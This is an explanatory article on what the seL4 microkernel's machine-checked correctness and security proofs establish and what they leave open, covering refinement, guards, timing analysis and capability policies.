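# What the seL4 correctness proof excludes and what it leaves open

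## The seL4 kernel and the statement that was proved

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control over the computer's hardware. Researchers at the University of New South Wales and at NICTA, a government-funded Australian research organisation, wrote it. In 2009 they finished a machine-checked mathematical proof that its C code behaves as a formal specification describes. To their knowledge no general-purpose kernel had such a proof before. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an article by one of the kernel's developers, lists autonomous aircraft, national security systems and electric cars from the manufacturer NIO among the places where it now runs. The seL4 Foundation coordinates the open-source work on it.

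In his introduction *The seL4 Microkernel*, Heiser (2025) calls the kernel "bug free" with respect to its specification. That qualification matters because the proof relates the kernel's code to a description of what the code should do. The proof's value to seL4's users therefore depends on what both the code and the description contain.

### Kernels and microkernels

A processor runs code in at least two modes. Code in privileged mode, or kernel mode, can reach all memory and every device, while code in user mode can reach only what the kernel permits. In *seL4*, the paper that announced the proof, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) define the kernel as the part of the system that runs in the most privileged mode. No layer beneath the kernel can contain a fault in it, so, as they point out, any such fault can undermine the rest of the system.

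In a conventional system such as Linux, the file system, the network software and the device drivers all run in privileged mode. Heiser estimates that the Linux kernel has around 20 million lines of source code and tens of thousands of bugs. Some of these bugs can let an attacker run their own code with full privilege.

A microkernel keeps in privileged mode only the code that cannot work outside it. File systems, network software and drivers run as ordinary user-level programs, each in its own region of memory, so a fault in one does not affect another unless the other relies on it. Heiser cites a 2018 study in which his own group found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of the known critical Linux compromises and reduced another 55% to below critical severity.

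Small size also makes a proof practical. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. seL4 has about ten thousand lines of code, compared with millions in Linux, and its developers designed it with the proof in mind.

### What seL4 provides

The kernel provides threads (the units of execution that the processor switches between), address spaces (the regions of memory that a program can access), and message passing between programs. It also turns interrupts, which are signals from hardware that need a response, into notifications that a user-level program can receive. Its only device driver is for the timer that drives its scheduler. File systems, networking and all other drivers run at user level.

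Even memory management happens largely outside the kernel. When the machine starts, the kernel keeps the memory it needs for its own fixed data and gives the rest to the first user-level program, which decides how to allocate it. To create a thread, a program must supply the memory where the kernel will keep that thread's records. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes", partly as a warning that most of the software in a finished product comes from somebody else and that the kernel's proof does not cover it.

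seL4 controls access to kernel objects, such as threads and pages of memory, through capabilities. A capability is a token that names an object and the rights its holder has over it. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* says that holders can delegate these rights in full. Programs cannot forge capabilities because the kernel stores them, and the kernel refuses any operation for which the caller presents no suitable capability.

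On Linux, a program downloaded from the internet normally inherits the rights of the user who runs it, so it can open that user's other files. On a capability system, the user gives the program one capability to read the input file and another to write the output file, and it can reach nothing else.

The seL4 kernel has a narrow interface. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) counts six system calls, which programs use to enter the kernel. Five require a capability, and the sixth gives up the processor. The interface is somewhat larger than this number suggests, because each type of kernel object has its own operations.

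### From specification to machine code

The proof concerns a chain of increasingly detailed representations of the kernel, starting with the abstract specification. This specification describes what the kernel does for every system call, interrupt and memory fault, but not how. It is precise about everything a user-level program can observe, including the binary format of arguments and the errors the kernel reports, and it uses sets, lists and trees where the real kernel uses pointers. In 2009 it was 4,900 lines long.

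The level below it is the detailed design, which the developers call the executable specification. They wrote a working prototype of the kernel in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into 13,000 lines of formal logic. This level contains the data structures and algorithms of the final kernel. The next level is the C code, which the developers wrote by hand for speed. On some processors, translation validation extends the chain to the machine code by checking that one particular compiled program does what the C code means.

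The scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification, it picks any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does no work. In the detailed design, it searches a series of queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first runnable thread it finds. The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers. The abstract specification permits every choice made at the lower levels, as well as some that are never made there.

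The reasoning from the abstract specification down to the C code is done in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write definitions and proofs in a formal logic, and a small core of the program accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of that logic. For the step from C to machine code, Klein and colleagues also use the proof assistant HOL4 and automatic solvers.

### The theorem

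The relation between code and specification has a name, refinement. Klein and colleagues define it through behaviours: a program C refines a program A if every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of A. For seL4, C is the kernel's code and A is the abstract specification. In words, for every starting state that satisfies the kernel's invariants, the set of outcomes of the C code lies within the set of outcomes that the specification allows. As a formula:

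∀ s: Inv(s) ⟹ C(s) ⊆ A(s)

Here s is the state of the machine when the kernel begins to run, together with the event that triggered it. Inv(s) means s satisfies the invariants. C(s) is the set of outcomes that the code can produce from s, and A(s) is the set that the specification allows. Both are sets because more than one outcome may be possible. For instance, an interrupt may or may not be waiting, and the specification deliberately leaves some choices open.

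The formula simplifies how the theorem compares the kernel's internal data. The code and specification store this data in different forms, for example a linked list in one and a tree in the other, so the theorem matches them through a fixed correspondence. It requires everything visible to user-level programs to be identical in both.

Inclusion alone would hold even for a kernel that hung forever, because such a kernel produces no outcomes and the empty set is a subset of every set. Klein and colleagues rule this out by also proving that every kernel call terminates and returns to user level, and that the code never fails or does anything undefined.

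An invariant is a property that holds in every state the system reaches. In seL4, for example, the idle thread is always idle and no other thread ever is, and kernel objects do not overlap in memory. By 2009 the team had proved more than 150 invariants across the levels of the specification. The condition Inv(s) is needed because the code relies on these properties. It omits checks that the invariants make redundant, so it might do anything if it starts from a state that violates them.

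Each run of the kernel restores the invariants before it ends, so the theorem applies again at the next entry. It therefore covers executions of any length, provided the invariants held in the first state. The 2009 proof did not cover the boot code, about 1,200 lines, which produces that first state.

### Why the theorem covers every input

The theorem holds "for every s", whereas a test checks only the values of s it is run on. Between entries into the kernel, the model allows user-level programs to change everything they have access to in any way. The result therefore holds for user behaviour that is "benign, buggy, or malicious", as Klein and colleagues put it, including hostile system calls that nobody has thought of yet.

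A test runs the code from one state and checks one outcome. Even in tiny programs, good testers can find it hard to see which states they have missed. Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, a short account for practitioners, gives a fragment of C that compares two integers x and y. If x is less than y the program computes x/y, and otherwise it computes y/x. Testing with x=4, y=2 and x=8, y=16 executes every line and takes every branch, which testers call full coverage. The program still divides by zero when x=0, y=−1 and when x=−1, y=0.

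Any competent tester would find these two cases, but Klein argues that no easy method finds all such cases in larger programs. Two 32-bit integers already have 2^64 combinations, and a kernel has vastly more possible states. A proof covers the combinations in groups, using a general argument for each group, and the proof assistant rejects the proof if a relevant case is missing.

Klein does not dismiss testing, and he observes that aircraft software is reliable without proofs of this kind. His point is that testing cannot be complete, because even after a million successful tests the next input could expose a bug, whereas the theorem covers every input as long as its premises hold.

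### The size of the code and of the proof

In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and generated parts, or about 23 lines per line of C. Klein writes that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", which matches the total without the boot code. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 for reusable tools and libraries.

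By 2014 the proofs and specifications together had reached 480,000 lines. In March 2026 Heiser put the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines and the proof base at "well over a million". The kernel has grown little in that time, but the developers have added theorems about security and machine code and extended the proofs to more processors. They also accept no change to the main version of the kernel that breaks an existing proof, so the proofs have to be updated along with the code.

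Isabelle has checked the proof, so nobody needs to read its million lines to trust the result. People still have to read the definitions in the theorem's statement, above all the specification, because Isabelle cannot check whether these describe what anybody wants.

### Four separate questions

On its page about the meaning of the theorem, the seL4 Foundation warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

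The abstract specification published in 2009 lets the scheduler pick the idle thread even when other threads are ready to run, so it does not guarantee that any useful thread ever runs. A kernel that idled forever would satisfy that part of the specification. The team ruled this out for the real kernel by also proving that the C code refines the detailed design, which includes the scheduler's priority rule.

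Whether a product built on seL4 behaves as its owner wants depends on four things: whether the kernel's code meets its specification, whether the specification is right, whether the proof's assumptions hold, and whether the system on top of the kernel is set up well. Each of these questions has a different kind of answer.

The theorem shows only that the code meets the specification. On its *seL4 Proofs* page, the seL4 Foundation claims this result for verified configurations, which are builds for particular processors and options that the proofs cover. Builds that use several processor cores, for example, are not yet covered.

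The proof does not establish that the specification is right. Klein and colleagues imagine a cynic who objects that the proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They concede the point but answer that mistakes are easier to find in the specification, which uses simpler concepts and is a third of the length of the C code when both are written in the same notation. This is a sensible answer, but a specification that is easier to check is only less likely to contain errors.

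The developers have also proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality (roughly, that no component changes or learns data without authority), and they test verified code to check whether the specified behaviour is what they intended. Both give evidence that the specification describes the right system, but neither can establish it. As Klein and colleagues observed in 2014, "the right system" is an idea in people's heads, and a proof can only compare one formal object with another.

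The assumptions concern hardware and code outside the proof. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the kernel may enter a state that violates the invariants, and the theorem does not cover what happens next. The Foundation presents the list of assumptions as complete. Heiser goes further and argues that a machine-checked proof cannot rest on an unstated assumption, because the proof would fail if an assumption it needed were missing.

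In the 2009 paper, the team reported that its simplified picture of the kernel's own memory rested on an informal argument, which the formal model did not oblige anyone to prove. The team disclosed this gap although nothing in Isabelle required it. An assumption built into the hardware model can escape the checker in the same way.

Whoever builds the product has to set up the system on top of the kernel. After start-up, the first user-level program creates all the others and distributes capabilities among them. If it gives a network driver a capability to write into the braking controller's memory, the kernel will allow the writes and still conform fully to its specification. The Foundation says that seL4 provides strong security "when used correctly". Moving memory allocation to user level shortened the kernel and its proof, but as Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009, the program that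 now allocates memory still has to be trustworthy.

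## Errors in the kernel code that the theorem rules out

A kernel whose every behaviour matches its specification cannot contain many common programming errors. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences, memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions among these errors, and describes their absence as "just a useful by-product of the proof". Klein adds injected code, calls that never return and unchecked user arguments.

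The proof shows that these errors cannot occur if its assumptions hold. For some of them, the team had to prove this separately at every place in the code where the error could arise. Others are ruled out because they would make the code deviate from its specification. A few are ruled out as much by the kernel's design as by the proof, or only in a narrower sense than the list's wording suggests.

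### Guards

The C standard does not define what a program does after certain operations, such as dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer (a pointer with the value zero, which refers to nothing). Programmers call this undefined behaviour. Compilers may assume that it never happens, so its effects range from a crash to silent corruption of data. To prove anything about C code, the seL4 team needed a mathematical definition of what each statement does, and that definition had to represent undefined behaviour explicitly.

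The *C parser*, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, supplies this definition. It translates a large subset of C into Simpl, a small programming language with a precise meaning in Isabelle's logic. It gives each risky operation a guard, a condition that must be true before the operation runs. According to lecture slides from UNSW (the University of New South Wales), "Guard f g c" runs the command c if the current state satisfies the condition g. Otherwise c does not run, and the outcome is a fault with the label f, which records the kind of error.

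According to Klein and colleagues, every pointer access has to meet such a condition, and so does every other operation that the 1999 C standard restricts. For 32-bit values the main conditions are these:

| Operation | Condition before it may run |
|---|---|
| Read or write through pointer p | p is not zero and has the right alignment for its type |
| Element i of an array of length N | 0 ≤ i < N |
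| Shift of an unsigned word by n bits | 0 ≤ n < 32 |
| Signed addition a + b | −2³¹ ≤ a + b ≤ 2³¹ − 1 |
| Signed division a / b | b ≠ 0, and not both a = −2³¹ and b = −1 |

Alignment means that an address is a multiple of a fixed number, such as four for a 32-bit word. Someone must prove that each guard's condition holds whenever the kernel reaches that guard, or Isabelle will not accept the theorem.

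### The division example with its guards

With its guards written out, Klein's division program, whose two tests missed two divisions by zero, looks like this:

```
if x < y:
    guard  y ≠ 0  and not (x = −2³¹ and y = −1)
    z = x / y
else:
    guard  x ≠ 0  and not (y = −2³¹ and x = −1)
    z = y / x
```

The second half of each guard covers an error that Klein does not mention. A 32-bit signed integer runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. Dividing −2³¹ by −1 should give 2³¹, one more than the largest value that fits, so C leaves the result undefined. On Intel-compatible processors this division raises the same exception as a division by zero. Either branch can perform this division, the first when x = −2³¹ and y = −1, the second when the values are swapped.

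To verify the program, one would have to prove the following for all x and y:

(x < y ⟹ y ≠ 0 ∧ ¬(x = −2³¹ ∧ y = −1)) ∧ (x ≥ y ⟹ x ≠ 0 ∧ ¬(y = −2³¹ ∧ x = −1))

The attempt fails because x < y allows y to be zero, which leaves the user with a goal that is false for any negative x when y = 0. The unprovable goals also show exactly which inputs are bad, namely the 2³¹ pairs with x negative and y = 0, the 2³¹ + 1 pairs with x = 0 and y zero or negative, and the two overflowing pairs. These are 2³² + 3 of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, so a test with random values would hit one about once in four billion runs.

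The programmer can repair the program by adding a check before each division, or by proving that x and y are always positive when the program reaches this point. If they prove this, both guards hold and no check is necessary at run time. Much of the seL4 proof works in this second way, using invariants in place of checks.

### Why no guard fails in seL4

Klein and colleagues count three things as failure in the C code: a kernel panic (a deliberate halt), an access to an invalid address, and any violation of the C standard. They then prove, function by function, a property they call correspondence. A C function corresponds to its counterpart in the detailed design if it cannot fail and every result it can produce matches one that the design permits. Both conditions need to hold only when the kernel's invariants hold at the start of the function.

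Most of the facts needed to prove the guards come from the invariants. One invariant states that no kernel object lies at address zero, and another that every object is aligned to its size. A pointer to a kernel object is therefore non-null and correctly aligned, as the guards require, and the team found these obligations "typically easy to discharge". Proving that every operation preserves the invariants took far more work.

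The kernel cannot reach a fault, because every run starts with the invariants intact and each function establishes the conditions that the next one relies on. By the same reasoning, the proof shows that all the assertions in the detailed design are true on every path. These assertions are statements the developers expected to be true at particular points.

Klein compares this with two less laborious techniques. A type-safe language, which checks pointers and array indices while the program runs, will catch a null pointer and raise an exception. By then an operating system may already have changed part of its state and have no safe way to continue. Static analysis tools look for errors automatically without running the code, but they cannot always establish that an access is safe when its safety depends on subtle properties of the algorithm, so the programmer would have to add redundant checks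 to satisfy them. Klein still recommends type-safe languages to anyone who can use them. He argues that functional correctness, and even the by-products of the proof, are far too hard for static analysis.

### Null pointers and crashes

Every pointer access carries a direct obligation to prove that the pointer is not null. Klein illustrates the danger with a Linux bug found in 2009 and believed to affect every version since May 2001. The bug let an ordinary local user run their own code with full kernel privilege through a null pointer. The absence of arithmetic exceptions, such as those from division by zero, must also be proved directly.

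Proving the broader claim that the kernel never crashes requires more than the guards. A processor can also raise an exception when the kernel accesses an address that the current address space does not map, and C has no concept of such mappings. The seL4 developers prevent this by giving every address space a fixed region that contains all the memory the kernel can use for its own data. They proved that this region is always present.

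Klein and colleagues conclude that the kernel can never crash "as long as our assumptions hold". In 2026 a crash occurred in a verified configuration. Unless the proof checker is at fault, such a crash must come from something the theorem assumes or does not cover.

### Buffer overflows and ill-typed pointers

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of an array and changes the memory next to it. If the code uses an array index, the guard on that index directly excludes the overflow. Kernel code also calculates addresses by hand, and the guards there are weaker, since a stray address may well pass them by being non-zero and correctly aligned.

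The match with the specification rules out these remaining cases. The formal model represents memory as a function from addresses to bytes, with no record of which type of data each byte belongs to. It therefore allows a write to the wrong address, which changes the bytes of some other object. In the detailed design that object stays the same, so the correspondence proof for the kernel function that made the write would fail.

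The theorem rules out pointers to the wrong type of data in a similar way. If the kernel read a thread's record as a table of capabilities, it would get a value inconsistent with the design. To rule this out, the team proved typing invariants, which state that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. seL4 breaks C's type rules in some places for speed, and Klein reports that the team had to prove each of those places safe.

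The typing invariants have one exception, which allows some references, for instance in ARM page tables, to point temporarily to objects that no longer exist. The team accepts these references because it proved that the kernel never follows them.

### Injected code

In a code injection attack, an intruder makes the kernel execute instructions of the intruder's choosing. No guard checks for this, so Klein rules it out from the specification, which lists everything the kernel may do. Running foreign code as part of the kernel is not on the list, so the verified code cannot do it.

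The team's C subset makes the argument easier to believe because it excludes function calls through pointers, which attackers often redirect. Heiser extends the claim to control-flow attacks such as return-oriented programming, in which the attacker overwrites return addresses on the stack so that fragments of the kernel's own code run in a harmful order. Return addresses exist only in the machine code, not in the C code that the proof covers, so ruling out these attacks also depends on translation validation or on trust in the compiler.

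### Unchecked user arguments

The specification also requires correct checking of arguments, because the specification covers bad arguments. If the C code left out a check, some input would lead to an outcome that the specification does not permit.

Most seL4 calls run in two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything. It then carries out the operation, which can no longer fail. A bad argument therefore never leaves an operation half done. If an interrupt stops a long operation, the kernel handles the interrupt and then restarts the call from the checking phase, so the operation continues only if its conditions still hold after any changes other programs have made.

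The kernel does not protect callers from the effects of their own calls. In Klein's example, a thread with enough rights can kill itself, because the specification allows it.

### Memory leaks

A memory leak occurs when a program requests memory and never gives it back. Klein writes that the absence of leaks in seL4 is "not purely" a result of the proof, and the design explains most of it. The kernel has no heap, the pool from which programs normally take memory as they need it. User-level programs supply the memory for every new kernel object, so the kernel cannot run out. A user-level program can still lose track of its own memory and run out.

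The proof also rules out the opposite error, reusing memory while something still refers to it. Before reusing a region, the kernel checks its record of which capability derives from which other, and goes ahead if the region's capability has no descendants there. This check is a comparison of pointers and takes almost no time, whereas searching the whole system for references would take far too long.

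That such a small check is enough follows from several invariants. Klein and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument:

- If an object contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere.
- A capability to an object inside a region always descends from the capability for that region.
- If one object refers to another, the kernel can find its way back from the second to the first.

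Suppose the region's capability has no descendants. By the second invariant, no capability to any object in the region exists, and by the first, none of those objects contains references to others. Anything elsewhere that still referred to one of those objects would have to be reachable from that object, which is impossible because the object contains no references. So nothing refers to the region, and the kernel can reuse it safely.

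### What "no arithmetic overflow" means

The developers' current list includes "no arithmetic overflows or exceptions". In 2009, Klein wrote more cautiously that the team took "special care" with integer overflow. In a shorter paper on the proof, Klein and colleagues claim "the absence of errors due to overflows", which is the most accurate of the three.

If a signed calculation in C goes out of range, the behaviour is undefined, so a guard applies and the proof excludes the case. Unsigned calculations wrap around instead, because C defines their result as the remainder after division by 2³² (for 32-bit words). A program may legally rely on this, so the C standard gives no reason to guard against it.

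Wrap-around can still cause a serious bug. Suppose a kernel tests whether a block of 512 bytes at address 4,294,967,040 ends below some limit. The sum wraps around to 256, so the test succeeds although the block runs past the end of memory. If the specification computed the sum without wrap-around, the C code would not match it and the proof would fail. But seL4's abstract specification also mostly uses machine words, as Klein and colleagues explain, so it could contain the same mistake, and the code would then match it. The proof would fail only if the error broke an invariant, such as the one that no two objects overlap.

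The theorem rules out undefined overflow everywhere, and harmful wrap-around wherever the specification or an invariant describes the correct result. Some additions in the kernel may still wrap.

### Undefined behaviour and the formal model of C

"No undefined behaviour" is also relative to the proof's formal model of C, which is deliberately more permissive than the C standard at a few points. The standard effectively forbids turning an integer into a pointer, but a kernel has to do this when it handles page tables, so the model allows it and treats it as most compilers do. The model also does not require memory to come from C's standard allocation function, which a kernel does not have.

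seL4's code contains operations that the C standard leaves undefined, but the proof shows that every operation has a defined meaning in the team's model. The proof does not establish that the compiler follows the same model. Translation validation addresses this for particular compiled kernels.

Elsewhere, the model is stricter than the C standard. C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the result can vary if two parts change the same data. Where this could matter, the tools require a proof that the functions in the expression change nothing.

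### The kernel stack

In his 2026 article, Heiser includes stack overflow among the errors that the verification excludes. The stack is the memory where a running program keeps its local variables and return addresses. If it grows beyond its limit, it overwrites adjacent memory. Heiser describes the kernel's stack as "strictly bounded" but does not name the proof or analysis that establishes the bound.

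The theorem about the C code cannot bound the kernel's stack use, because its model keeps local variables apart from the rest of memory and lets function calls nest to any depth without using space. To keep this separation valid, the team banned taking the address of a local variable. A bound on the stack has to come from the machine code, where local variables and return addresses take up memory.

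The kernel's stack use very likely has a fixed limit. The kernel uses one stack for all threads. *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) reports that the kernel never stores function pointers, so a tool can work out every possible chain of calls. Recursion, where a function directly or indirectly calls itself, occurs in only two places, and the correctness proof shows that the functions there do not call themselves more than once. The number of chains is therefore finite, so one of them uses the most stack, and that amount can be found by addition. Somebody still has to do the addition for each compiled kernel and check that the reserved space is large enough.

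### Termination

Every call into seL4 returns. Klein and colleagues proved this about the kernel's model, which is far easier to reason about than the C code, and the refinement theorem extends the result to the C code. The C code does contain infinite loops, but according to Blackham and colleagues, the kernel enters one only when an assertion fails, and the proof shows that no assertion fails.

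The theorem guarantees that every kernel call terminates, but it doesn't limit how long a call takes. A call that returned after a year would satisfy it. Designers of car brakes or medical implants need such a limit, because a late response there can be as harmful as a wrong one.

### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is the longest it can ever take. Measurement gives only the longest time observed, so Blackham and colleagues calculated a limit from the kernel's 10,271 machine-code instructions. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first sound and complete analysis of its kind for an operating-system kernel with memory protection.

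The method starts from a graph of the machine code. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions without branches, and each edge is a possible jump. A model of the processor assigns every block i a worst-case time cᵢ. If nᵢ is the number of times the block runs, the longest possible path takes

max Σ cᵢ · nᵢ

subject to two kinds of constraint. The kernel must leave every block as often as it enters it, and no loop may run more often than its known limit. A standard solver for integer optimisation problems finds the maximum.

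When the processor's behaviour was uncertain, the team assumed the worst. The manufacturer did not specify the order in which the cache (a small, fast memory) replaced its contents, so the team assumed it could use only a quarter of the cache's 32 kilobytes. It also assumed that every access that might miss the cache took 100 cycles. The team entered the limits for all 56 loops by hand. The calculation took around four hours.

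seL4 ignores interrupts during most of its own execution and looks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points. The longest stretch between these points, plus the time to deliver the interrupt, gives the longest delay before a device driver hears from its device. The initial analysis put the worst delays at around one second, which is useless for most control systems. The developers added more points at which the kernel checks for interrupts and redesigned the scheduler. Proving the new scheduler correct took nine person-months. Klein and colleagues report these results for the improved kernel on a 532 MHz ARM processor:

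| Reason for entering the kernel | Calculated limit | Longest time observed |
|---|---|---|
| System call | 436 µs | 81 µs |
| Undefined instruction | 77 µs | 43 µs |
| Page fault | 78 µs | 41 µs |
| Interrupt | 45 µs | 14 µs |

The true maximum lies between the two columns. For the delay before an interrupt reaches its driver, the safe limit is 481 µs, the sum of the limits for a system call and an interrupt. The observed figure is 95 µs. Klein and colleagues think that most of the gap comes from pessimism in the analysis, but for safety they have to assume otherwise. They consider half a millisecond acceptable for many real-time systems, but not all. When they published the figures, some of the changes that made the kernel faster had no proofs.

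These limits are weaker evidence than the correctness theorem because they come from a separate analysis tool with its own model of the processor, and Isabelle does not check them. Loop limits set by hand are also an obvious source of mistakes. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) addressed this problem in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS* by proving loop limits and the impossibility of certain paths in the C code, then using translation validation to carry the results to the machine code.

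The analysis then lapsed. Arm stopped publishing worst-case instruction times for its processors, according to *WCET*, the Trustworthy Systems research group's page on the project, and nobody was maintaining the analysis tool. Sillitoe and colleagues write that, as a result, seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

In March 2026 Heiser wrote that his group had "recently re-established the analysis" on 64-bit RISC-V, a processor architecture with openly available designs. Sillitoe and colleagues, Heiser among them, gave the details in July. A new tool can process the complete kernel in about three hours, but it uses placeholder values, assuming three cycles for every instruction that does not use memory and ten repetitions for every loop. With these values the longest system call takes about 21 million cycles and an interrupt about 470,000.

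Sillitoe and colleagues call the result no more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is not an upper limit either, since a loop that runs more than ten times could take the kernel past it. So far the group has re-established only the ability to run the analysis. In the title of one slide, they call the figure a "first end-to-end result", and they conclude that it is an estimate today and will become a guarantee later.

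The group still lacks real instruction times and limits for some loops. For the instruction times, it simulates an open processor design called CVA6, takes the longest delay it sees, and then uses an automatic checker to prove that the delay cannot be longer. It expects to finish the instruction times in early 2027. The loops are harder to limit than they were in 2011, when Blackham and colleagues found that every loop had a fixed limit. In the current kernel, a handful of loops run through structures whose size depends on the system, such as queues of waiting messages. For these, the group will need either a formula with the size as a variable or more points at which the kernel checks for interrupts.

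Even a sound limit would only restrict delay. It would not stop one program from learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

### Systems that freeze although the kernel does not

A product can hang even when its kernel works correctly. On seL4, the highest-priority thread that is ready to run gets the processor. If that thread loops forever, the kernel still handles each interrupt and returns, but no lower-priority thread ever runs, so the machine appears frozen to the user. Klein acknowledges that bad drivers and applications remain possible, and that keeping control of a runaway program requires a correct setup.

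A newer variant of the kernel, called MCS (for mixed-criticality systems), gives designers a better tool against this. A thread can run only if it holds a capability for processor time, which sets a budget and a period. Heiser's example is a network driver that may use 2 µs in every 10 µs. If the driver loops forever, it still takes no more than 20% of the processor, leaving the rest for the control loop.

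In March 2026 Heiser expected the proof for this variant in 2027, but by July Sillitoe and colleagues had reported that the team had completed it for RISC-V. Budgets alone do not guarantee that a critical task meets its deadline, because the calculation must also include the time that the kernel itself takes. Until sound limits are available, designers can measure delays under heavy load and add a safety margin, which Klein and colleagues describe as industry practice.

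## The security theorems and the systems they apply to

Functional correctness does not make a kernel secure. If the abstract specification contained a system call that copied any page of memory to any program that asked, C code that correctly implemented that call would satisfy the theorem. seL4's specification contains no such call, but it describes each operation separately, and it is hard to tell from thousands of lines of these descriptions what a hostile program could achieve by combining operations.

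The developers therefore proved further theorems about the specification. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved that no component can change data without authority (integrity) and that no component can gain authority beyond a fixed limit (authority confinement). In 2013, the developers also proved that no component can obtain data without authority (confidentiality). The 2011 proofs took about ten person-months, a small fraction of the effort behind functional correctness, because the team could work on the specification and use refinement to extend the results to the C code.

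The security theorems hold for a product built on seL4 only if it is configured in certain ways.

### Policies

A running seL4 system can hold hundreds of thousands of capabilities, which is far too many for a readable statement of who may change what. Sewell and colleagues replaced this detail with a policy. The designer gives every thread and kernel object a label, usually the name of the component it belongs to, and draws arrows between labels. An arrow (a, r, b) means that a may have authority r over b. There are only a few kinds of authority:

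| Authority | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read, Write | Reading or changing memory |
| Send, Receive | Passing messages through an endpoint, a kernel object where senders and receivers meet |
| Reset | Cancelling messages that wait at an endpoint |
| Grant | Sending capabilities along with messages |
| Control ("Everything" in the 2011 paper) | Anything else, which the model treats as complete control of the target |

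The last row is deliberately crude. For example, a capability to another component's thread counts as Control because its holder can write to the thread's registers and so make it do anything.

A kernel state conforms to a policy if every authority held in that state appears as an arrow in the policy. Capabilities are the main source of authority, but Sewell and colleagues list several others, including two that an audit of capabilities alone would miss. A page table gives a component authority over the memory it maps, whether or not the component holds a capability to that memory. A thread waiting to send a message also has authority, because the kernel, for speed, does not check the capability again when the message goes through.

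### Integrity and authority confinement

Suppose a thread with label a enters the kernel in state s, and s conforms to a policy P that is well formed for a (defined below). The integrity theorem then holds for every state s′ in which the kernel call can end, and for every kernel object x:

label(x) = a, or x is the same in s′ as in s, or P permits a to make this change to x

The kernel may do anything to a's own objects on a's behalf. Outside a's label, it may make only the changes that the policy permits, which the theorem lists. If a has Send authority to an endpoint where a thread of component b is waiting for a message, the kernel may put the message into that thread's registers and set the thread running. It may change those registers only if the transfer completes. Similar rules limit changes to user-level memory and to the kernel's record of which capability derives from which.

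Authority confinement adds that s′ also conforms to P. The integrity theorem therefore applies again at the next call, so the limits on single calls extend to any sequence of calls. If the policy contains no arrow from a network driver to a key store, no sequence of system calls by the driver can change the key store's memory, whatever code the driver runs. Components can still pass authority to each other within the policy.

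Both theorems have the same premises:

- The state conforms to the policy.
- The policy is well formed for the running component.
- The kernel's invariants hold, and the current thread is active unless the kernel is handling an interrupt.
- The policy's subject, a, is the label of the current thread.

The functional correctness proof already established the third premise for every entry into the kernel, and the fourth only specifies whose authority counts, so the designer has to establish the first two.

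A policy is well formed for a component a if it meets four conditions, three of which are described here. First, a must have no Control over any other label, since it could otherwise make another component act for it, which would make the separation pointless. Second, a must have all authority over itself. Third, no Grant arrow may connect different labels, because a sender that can place a capability among the receiver's can later remove it, which gives the sender power over the receiver.

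The last condition concerns interrupts. An interrupt can arrive while any component is running, and the theorem attributes the kernel's response to that component. If an interrupt can deliver a message to some thread, the policy must therefore also allow the running component to send to that thread. Sewell and colleagues present this as a simplification they hoped to revisit.

These conditions restricted how people could build systems. In 2011, seL4's fast mechanism for calling a server gave the client so much authority that both had to share a label. Designers who wanted the theorem to apply could not use this mechanism between components that distrusted each other. Sewell and colleagues had planned a replacement but not yet built it.

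A designer can also meet the conditions without gaining anything. If every object in the system has the same label, the policy is well formed and every state conforms to it, but the theorem rules out no changes. The theorem's practical value depends entirely on the policy, and Isabelle cannot check whether a policy separates the right things.

### Components that the theorem does not limit

Some components need more authority than a well-formed policy allows. The developers' standard example is a secure access controller, a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, with different security classifications. No data may pass between A and B. The routing software is a complete copy of Linux, which nobody could verify, so the design gives it access to only one network in its lifetime. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager destroys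 the router and creates a new one with access to the other network.

The policy is well formed for the router, so the theorem limits what Linux can do. It is not well formed for the router manager, which fully controls the router and has access to both networks. The manager could connect one router to both networks at once, and the kernel would carry out its requests.

Sewell and colleagues therefore stated the theorem separately for each running component. Over a sequence of kernel calls, the designer applies the theorem whenever an untrusted component runs and a proof about the manager's code whenever the manager runs. If the manager reconfigures the system, a new policy applies from then on.

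In *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012) report that the team had so far proved that no data flows between the networks in a simple model where the manager follows a fixed list of steps and the router may attempt anything. The team had also written a more detailed specification of the manager, as a step towards its C code. With this approach, designers don't have to verify millions of lines of Linux, but they still have to verify the manager.

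### Availability

The seL4 Foundation lists availability as a third security property, which it defines as preventing an application from interfering with other applications' access to resources. For memory, much of this follows from integrity, because a program would have to change something outside its own label to take away another component's page or capability. A program also cannot use up a shared pool of kernel memory, because components supply the memory for their own kernel objects.

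The protection is weaker for messages. Any capability to an endpoint, even one with no rights, can sometimes cause a reset that removes a waiting sender or receiver. Two components that share an endpoint can therefore disrupt each other's communication, and the policy has to include this as Reset authority. Integrity gives no protection for processor time, because a runaway high-priority thread doesn't change other threads' data. Designers have to choose priorities and budgets carefully, or give each group of threads a fixed share of time.

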